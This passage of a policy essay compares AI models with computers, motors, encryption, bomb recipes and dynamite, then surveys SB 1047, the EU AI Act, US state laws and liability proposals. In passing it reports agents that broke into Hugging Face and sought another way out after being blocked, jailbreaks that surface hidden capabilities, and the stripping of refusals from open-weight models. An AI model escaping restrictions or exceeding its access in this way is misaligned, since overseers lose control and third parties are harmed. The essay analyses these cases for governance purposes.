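In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hacker conference, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except one. He contrasted wheels with cars. Bank robbers use wheels to escape, but nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A parliament that thinks hands-free phones are dangerous can ban them from cars, because a car without one is still a car. Lawmakers tend to treat a program the same way, as a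 feature the manufacturer could leave out. But the closest anyone can come to a computer without the forbidden program is a complete computer with added software that watches the owner and blocks that program. Doctorow calls this software spyware.

The comparison with computers works well for a language model's everyday skills but much less well for its specialised knowledge. Writing to a victim takes the same skill as writing to a customer, so a developer can't remove one and keep the other. But O'Brien and colleagues kept text on biological threats out of a model's training data and found no measurable drop in its performance on subjects outside biology. A computer maker can't make a similar exclusion, because every program uses the same small set of basic instructions.

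Whether restrictions on software work also depends on who owns the computer it runs on. Software companies once put deliberate defects on their floppy disks to stop copying. Honest buyers couldn't make backups, but once an expert had cracked a program, others shared the cracked version. Someone who trains the refusals out of an open-weight model and uploads the result does what that expert did. A company that hosts its model avoids this problem because the model runs on the company's own computers. For the same reason, Doctorow's complaint about strangers setting rules on a machine against its owner's wishes doesn't apply. His prediction that control over networks ends in surveillance has held up better, since AI companies now store conversations and check identities to catch misuse.

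The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a similar argument about electric motors in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, a written statement to a US Senate forum. He calls a motor a technology and a blender or an electric car an application, and argues that regulators can only work out the risks of an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng thinks the computation used to train a model is, like horsepower, a poor measure of risk. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter against the California bill SB 1047, he adds that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too small to be useful. That would deprive the public of dialysis machines, even if it also got rid of guided bombs.

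One reason people don't blame motor makers for bombs is that a motor contributes so little to one. The builder still has to know how to make the rest, and a more powerful motor doesn't help with that. The comparison fits an AI model that only helps a bomb-maker with invoices, but a more capable model can do more of the design work, which may determine whether an unskilled person can build a bomb at all.

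Doctorow also used the example of a motor in a blender, which counts against Ng. The motor in a blender can't do a dishwasher's job, so the blender is limited to blending. But a computer sold as a music player is still a complete computer. A shop's chatbot is like the music player because it contains everything the underlying model learned, and a jailbreak may bring that out. A regulator who inspected only the shop's application could miss what a jailbreak might bring out.

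### Search engines and bomb recipes

Narayanan and Kapoor treated a chatbot as a kind of search engine when they argued that instructions for making pathogens were already on the internet. If a chatbot, like a search engine, supplies information that people can find anyway, it adds little risk. Ng uses the Olympics to make the point. ChatGPT will tell anyone to find a good coach and train hard, but winning a medal remains very difficult.

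But a search engine can only find a page on growing cells, while a model can read a beginner's description of a failed culture and suggest what went wrong. The better models are at this, the weaker the comparison with search engines. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI seemed to give beginners only modest help, so the comparison fit beginners using that year's models fairly well. It fits newer models less well if Anthropic is right about how much its strongest models can help.

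Ng expects a warning before AI makes biological weapons easy to make, because drug companies, which have far more money than terrorists, would first use it to produce many cures cheaply. This argument might hold for newly designed weapons, but it is weaker for known ones, since a terrorist copying a known pathogen doesn't need to invent anything or run clinical trials.

The United States has already had a long debate about restricting dangerous information. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes her first draft as covering any online information about how to make bombs. The Reporters Committee's *Senate passes bill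 restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995) describes the draft as slightly narrower, applying to anyone with reason to know that the information could be used to make a bomb. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said even that version would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb.

The Senate passed a version of the ban on bomb-making instructions that covered only people who intended or knew that someone would use the information for a crime. Negotiators from the two chambers removed the ban in 1996 and asked the Justice Department for a study. The department reported in 1997 that bomb recipes were easy to find in reference books, the underground press and the internet, that criminals had probably used them, and that a law aimed at intent could be constitutional. Congress passed such a law in 1999. It allows up to 20 years in prison for distributing instructions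 with the intent that someone use them in a federal crime of violence, or for giving them to someone the distributor knows is planning one. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net* reported that sceptics expected most bomb-making information online to remain protected speech.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the episode as a warning against sweeping restrictions on new technologies. Like an AI developer, a publisher doesn't know what people will do with the information it provides. That partly explains why the law ended up so narrow, but Congress narrowed it mainly to protect free speech. Congress's own study found that the recipes did help criminals. A bookshop may still refuse to stock a bomb manual that the state can't ban, so the episode is a good argument against jailing people for publishing facts but a poor one against a company refusing to answer a question.

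A chatbot also differs from a website because its user may reveal what he is planning. OpenAI requires a model to refuse someone who says he wants to blow up a building. This rule resembles the second offence in the 1999 law, which depends on what a particular recipient intends. Someone who publishes a model's weights, like someone who publishes a website, has no way to find out what users are planning.

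### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had the best methods almost to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how American officials spent much of the next quarter-century trying to limit the consequences.

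The government's oldest tool was export control. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption products as munitions, and in 1994 officials refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a powerful computer could try in turn, and each extra bit doubles the work. Large companies therefore made a weak version for export. Many smaller ones couldn't afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to Americans as well. The rules also had absurd results, such as allowing the engineer Phil Karn to send a cryptography book abroad but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

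The second proposal was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. It would have given telephones strong encryption, but two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key and released the halves when the police had legal authority. Companies didn't have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many that others would follow. Of 320 public comments, two were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the access meant for the police.

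Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys, and offered looser export rules in return, but that failed too. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive objection was the industry's warning that the policy would hold back the growth of American technology companies.

Meanwhile the Justice Department was investigating Phil Zimmermann, who in 1991 had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. People had uploaded it only to American sites, but it soon spread abroad, which might have counted as illegal export. Tailored Access' *Looking Back at the Start of the Crypto Wars* quotes Zimmermann as saying that the investigation made PGP more popular. The government dropped the case in early 1996.

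Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had devised. Officials replied that it was a munition and that he needed a licence, at first even for the paper explaining it. He sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech because they gave officials unlimited discretion over what he could publish. But the court later withdrew the opinion, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. A judge had dismissed Karn's similar claim in 1996.

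In September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan credit court rulings and executive action for the change, but the record in court was mixed, so commercial pressure probably mattered more. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute had estimated that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

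PGP was software that anyone could copy, and once it was on the internet no government could recall it. This is strong evidence that model weights can't be recalled once they are online, since anyone can copy them too. The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, as officials had hoped, but the delay harmed lawful users.

Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, and that good outcome depended on encryption mostly protecting people. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it doesn't break into anyone's computer, whereas a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. AI is also harder to produce. One programmer could write PGP using published mathematics, but training a leading model takes a company with an enormous number of specialised chips, so there are few suppliers to control until open-weight models catch up.

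Apart from the withdrawal, Bernstein's case is hard to use in defense of releasing weights because weights differ from source code. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program has translated it. Weights are nearly the reverse, since a computer uses the numbers directly and nobody can read a method from them as a programmer reads code.

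### Free tools for finding bugs

Kapoor and Narayanan's most relevant example for hacking is automated bug-finding. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. These engines and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download the tools for free, but they became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to their own systems and the security industry paid for much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models would need extraordinary measures if society absorbed that change without them.

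They admit that earlier changes in security were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines.

The older tools also required a skilled person to turn their results into an attack. A fuzzer detects crashes, but someone then has to work out whether a crash is exploitable and write the attack, which few people can do. Claude Mythos 5.1 did that work itself in Anthropic's Firefox test. Both the tools and the model automate bug-finding, but the tools were safe partly because few people could use the results.

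Defenders also fixed the flaws they found. Ng argues that exposing flaws favours defenders because open-source projects patch them quickly. The backlog of unfixed flaws from Anthropic's scans counts against this. Ng makes an exception for unequal opponents, such as a state with advanced AI attacking a regional bank. Hospitals and schools may usually be outmatched in the same way.

### Banknotes, chemicals and dynamite

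Some general-purpose machines do block a particular use. In *Lockdown* (fedxc, 2012), an online discussion of Doctorow's argument, a commenter pointed out that many printers, scanners and image editors already had restrictions against counterfeiting money. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, and colour copiers that detect it won't make a usable copy.

Colour photocopiers can refuse to copy banknotes by detecting a pattern of rings printed on them, without knowing anything about the user's purpose. The central bank designs the pattern, which hardly ever appears on anything else, and few honest people need a perfect colour copy of a banknote. A model can be equally strict about a short list of recognisable outputs, such as the genetic sequence of a known pathogen, but a fraudulent email has no comparable mark. The restriction is also easy to avoid, because a counterfeiter can install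 an image editor that lacks it, just as a user can replace an open-weight model's safeguards.

Chemical controls are a better precedent for harms that do depend on the user's purpose. European Union law bars the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations without a licence, because bomb-makers use them, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Farmers and manufacturers can still buy them. The restriction applies at the point of sale, where the seller sees each customer, and a bomb-maker has to buy more chemicals for each bomb.

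This example partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the defence acts after someone already has the recipe. Congress made a similar choice in 1996. Feinstein complained in the Congressional Record that negotiators had gutted her ban on bomb instructions, but she welcomed their decision to restore her amendment on taggants, markers that manufacturers add to explosives so that investigators can trace them. However, the provider of a hosted model can act as the chemical seller does, because it sees each request, can ask who is making it, and can stop serving a customer. Once the weights are public, others can run the model without the provider, so the model is more like the recipe.

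Kapoor and Narayanan themselves cite dynamite as a case in which society accepted wider state powers. They write that terrorists' widespread use of it contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance. Like AI, dynamite is useful to many people and greatly increases the damage one person can do.

Alfred Nobel made dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into a porous earth, which kept it from exploding at the slightest knock. This protected against accidents but not against bombers, whom governments dealt with by regulating people. Britain's Explosive Substances Act of 1883, passed during an Irish republican bombing campaign, made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances unless the owner could show a lawful purpose. Miners kept using dynamite, so restricting who may have a dangerous tool needn't destroy its usefulness, though this doesn't prove that every new government power was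 necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI won't be the last dual-use digital technology, and they fear that governments would keep expanding their powers with each new one.

### When anyone can download the model

The older technologies differ from AI models in four main ways, and how a developer releases a model changes only two of them.

| | Computer, motor or PGP after release | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
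|---|---|---|---|
| Maker can see each use | No | Yes | No |
| Maker can withdraw it | No | Yes | No |
| Gives an unskilled user expert help | Very little by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Can choose and take steps towards a goal | No | Yes, with tools | Yes, with tools |

On the question of control, the comparisons with computers, motors and encryption fit open-weight models best. Their makers lost sight of them on release, as does a developer who publishes weights. Requiring that developer to prevent every later misuse would be like requiring Zimmermann to prevent every misuse of PGP. The same comparisons are weak support for the claim that a company can't control a hosted model, because the company doesn't lose sight of the model on release. A company that hosts a model is more like a chemical seller or a search engine operator.

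Publishing the weights doesn't remove the other two differences. A downloaded model can still supply skill, and with tools it can still act. The closest older example of software that acts is the computer worm, which spreads without anyone directing it. Companies learned to deal with worms through better operating systems and faster patching, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as a success for defences outside the technology. But a worm follows fixed instructions, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for another way out after OpenAI closed the first. A provider can shut down such agents on its own servers, as OpenAI did, but not on a stranger's computer.

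How well these comparisons apply to an open-weight model therefore depends on what it can do. For a model that writes emails and simple programs, the comparison with a computer holds almost entirely, and free release is as reasonable as selling laptops. For a model that could turn software crashes into working attacks for a beginner, PGP is a precedent only in that it couldn't be recalled once released. That makes the decision to release such a model more important, because the developer can't control the model afterward.

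## Should the law place duties on model developers or on those who use models?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take care that their models did not cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In the debate over the bill, some people wanted to regulate developers and others wanted to regulate how models are used.

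### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of those models. It addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the act would be a crime when done by a person. The bill therefore dealt with both misuse and misalignment. It applied a simple test of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

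The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety protocol with a procedure for testing.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
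- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus damages. Developers could not use a contract to pass this liability to their customers.

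Earlier drafts of California's AI safety bill were stricter. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic asked for the amendment that stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before any harm was imminent. Brookings also found that some opponents had misdescribed the bill by claiming that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could end in catastrophe, when the final text required only reasonable care.

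### Ng, Bengio and the veto

Andrew Ng wrote in TIME that the bill mistakenly regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications, an argument he also makes using the example of electric motors. Because a provider can't determine what people will do with its model, he wanted laws against particular uses. He welcomed a Senate bill against sexual deepfakes and federal action against fake product reviews. He also feared that compliance costs would discourage open models, which academics need for studying AI safety.

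In both of Ng's examples, there is a wrongdoer to pursue and the victim can still complain. Pursuing the wrongdoer afterwards is a much weaker remedy when someone releases a pathogen. Murder is already illegal, so a further law against using AI to commit it would add little deterrence.

In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, argued for placing duties on developers. He wrote that society does not let makers of drugs, aircraft or food "grade their own homework". He also cited an open image model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. Once such a model is released, the law can no longer reach everyone at once. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill,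 helped arrange the article's publication.

Bengio's other reason was competition. A legal duty applies to every large developer, so a careful company loses less to a careless one. This addresses the problem in which each of ten developers correctly reasons that its own refusal would achieve little. The bill does less to address his complaint that companies grade their own homework. Auditors would have checked compliance, but each developer would still have designed its own tests.

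In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) partly agreed with Ng. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. But he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive models the bill covered. Protein models support his point, because they can be built for less than the bill's $100 million threshold. His warning is a reason to choose covered models by what they can do, which would still put the duty on developers.

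The industry was also split, with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposing the bill and Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supporting it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### Europe's two tracks

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
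|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The company that supplies the model | The company that supplies the finished system, and the organisation that uses it |
| What triggers them | The model's general abilities, with extra duties for the most capable, presumed to be those trained with over 10^25 operations | The purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or controlling a medical device |
| Main duties | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most capable, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Risk management, good data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight |
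| When they apply | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same, with lower limits for small companies |

Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a program built on a general-purpose model. The model's developer, the company that builds the program and the employer each have duties they cannot pass to the others. The developer has to document the model for the company, and the company has to test whether the ranking is accurate. The employer has to tell applicants that the program is in use and assign a competent person to oversee it.

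The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed them, according to the National Law Review. For now, Europe's rules for developers are further along than most of its rules for users. The Omnibus also added bans aimed at AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The Act's fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

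### Illinois, New York and Congress

In 2025, California passed SB 53, a milder law than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

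Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. He blamed Congress and the president for not passing something similar (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build the most advanced models (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). They must assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

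SB 315 also brings back independent audits, as Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* explains. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. These state laws put duties on developers, but mostly to assess and disclose. Under them, officials can learn of an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face sooner than they did under OpenAI's own timetable, but the decision to release a model remains largely with the company.

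Laws about uses have met at least as much resistance as laws about developers. In 2024 Colorado passed an act regulating AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A law about uses affects every employer and lender that adopts AI, so it can have more opponents than a law covering a handful of laboratories.

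Congress may divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic representative, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed also letting stricter state laws on developers stand. Democrats take control of the House in January.

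This division has some logic, because a model is the same in Chicago and Salt Lake City, while schools, hospitals and courts differ. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, drew a similar line at a panel on 1 December. He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. But he objected to freezing state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His bill to regulate developers had failed in Utah after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

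Until Congress acts, the main federal measure is a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. Under its terms, the companies would set up internal controls and hire outside auditors.

### Who pays after a misuse?

Regulation sets duties in advance, while liability determines who pays for harm afterwards. If safety were a property of the model, liability would be simple, because a company would pay only when its model was less safe than promised. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this simplicity helps explain why people believe safety is a property of the model.

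Suppose a swindler uses an open-weight model, running on a cloud company's servers, to write an email that tricks an accountant into paying him $50,000. The developer trained the model, which worked exactly as the developer had described. The cloud company ran it, a mail provider delivered the message, and a bank made the payment. The swindler is most to blame, but nobody can find him.

By the least-cost-avoider principle, the bank should stop the payment. The cloud company is best placed to notice an account that sends hundreds of such requests, because it has the records and the developer does not. *AI safety is not a model property* therefore proposes that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a first step and concede it won't be enough. The proposal would not reach people who run models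 on their own computers, and it would require companies to watch many innocent customers.

Holding a company liable for its own agents, as was proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, is a much easier case. OpenAI had trained, hosted and run the agents, so it could not have shared the blame with a customer. Assigning liability is harder when a customer runs the agent and decides what it may access.

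Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would go much further. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that negligence, the usual basis for such lawsuits, is too narrow a test. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he should have been driving such a large car at all. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing after a disaster, even if it knew that its safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil prefers strict liability, under which people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the resulting injuries however careful they were.

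A hypothetical example shows how negligence and strict liability differ. A developer could spend $20 million on a safeguard that nobody else uses, which would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 5% to 2%. This would reduce expected harm by $30 million, so society would benefit. Under negligence, the developer can skip the safeguard because it isn't standard practice, and keep the $20 million. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the disaster, so spending $20 million would save it an expected $30 million.

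This works only while the company can pay. If it has assets and insurance worth $10 billion, a disaster costing $100 billion is no worse for it than one costing $10 billion. Weil's answer is punitive damages for near misses, cases in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more. If N near misses happen for every catastrophe, a court can charge each one with 1/N of the catastrophe's cost. The largest catastrophe that the company then has to take into account is

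L = N × C

where C is the most it can pay at once. With 1,000 near misses, L is $10 trillion in this example, but with ten it is only $100 billion. A court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, which is the same number that nobody has when deciding whether to refuse a request.

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, supported the bill's rules but thought them too weak, because following today's best practices doesn't make a model safe. He wanted developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that they would also have to convince an insurer before release. He objected to basing penalties on the cost of training, as the final bill still did, because that cost may have little to do with the danger.

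Weil argues that AI differs from guns because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards against misuse. This distinction fails for ordinary emails, because the model lacks the context to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Weil could reply that a developer whose product does more good than harm can raise its prices to cover the damages, but a developer that gives its weights away cannot. He accepts that tougher rules may inhibit open development and thinks the danger from the most capable models justifies this. His argument is persuasive for pathogens but much less so for email.

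He also says that nobody could sue over AI-generated election propaganda, and that even with liability, companies will spend too little on safety research that benefits their rivals. Because of these limits, other scholars see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects that secondary role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and he was still proposing strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

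### Should governments stop a release?

A stronger measure than any of these is to forbid a company to release a model. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised "AI as Normal Technology" and agreed that its account of AI's economic effects matched the evidence so far. He was less confident about danger. He argued that past technologies are a poor guide if AI begins to improve itself, since cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", and that even developers don't know which risks will emerge from their models. If AI is treated as abnormal, he wrote, governments must stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

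Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with encryption and dynamite. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject all such measures. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as modest. But they worry that restrictions will escalate, because if public models are only months behind, a government that wants to keep a capability scarce must go on to restrict open weights, then license each release, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

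Kapoor and Narayanan also admit a weakness in their own proposal. Strengthening hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the US federal government is good at this. A restriction needs only an executive order, and its burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Restrictions should therefore be compared with the defences that governments are likely to fund rather than those they ought to fund. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that relying on restrictions could end badly if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train.

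The US government's restriction on Claude Fable 5 the next month was less extraordinary than a general ban, because it was temporary and followed an actual jailbreak. The government could impose it only because Anthropic hosted the model. Thompson's argument is therefore much stronger for open weights, where a government has only one chance to act. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on open weights to lose their effect fastest, as other developers catch up.

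### Working back from the harm

Lawmakers can start with each harm, as safety engineers do, and trace it back through everyone who could have prevented it, rather than always placing duties on developers or always on users.

| Harm | Useful duty on the developer | Useful duty on others |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Little beyond account monitoring, if it hosts the model | Banks confirm unusual payments |
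| Unfair hiring decisions | Document the model's limits | Software company tests the ranking; employer oversees it |
| Sexual images of real people | Filter training data and refuse nudity | Platforms remove images; payment firms cut off sellers |
| Help with a pathogen | Test for the capability and restrict access or remove it | DNA suppliers screen orders |
| Agent exceeds its permissions | Train and test its disposition; ship safe defaults | Operator limits its access and watches alerts |

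Sexual images show why one duty is rarely enough. The woman in a picture knows whether she consented to it, but the model has no information about this. Under the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, she can notify a platform, which then has to remove the image. Charities already keep databases of images that victims have reported, and companies that compile training data could check their data against them. One supplier's check would benefit every model trained on its data. The law can thus supply the information about consent that the model lacks, but only after someone has made the image.

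The choice also depends on who is fit to carry out each duty. The regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal list four qualities that regulation requires: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act. AI developers have expertise and capacity but are not independent, which is the reason for Illinois's outside audits. A victims' charity is independent and represents the people at risk, but it can't retrain a model. A small employer may have no technical expertise, so a duty to oversee its hiring software is meaningless unless the developer has to explain what the model can't do.
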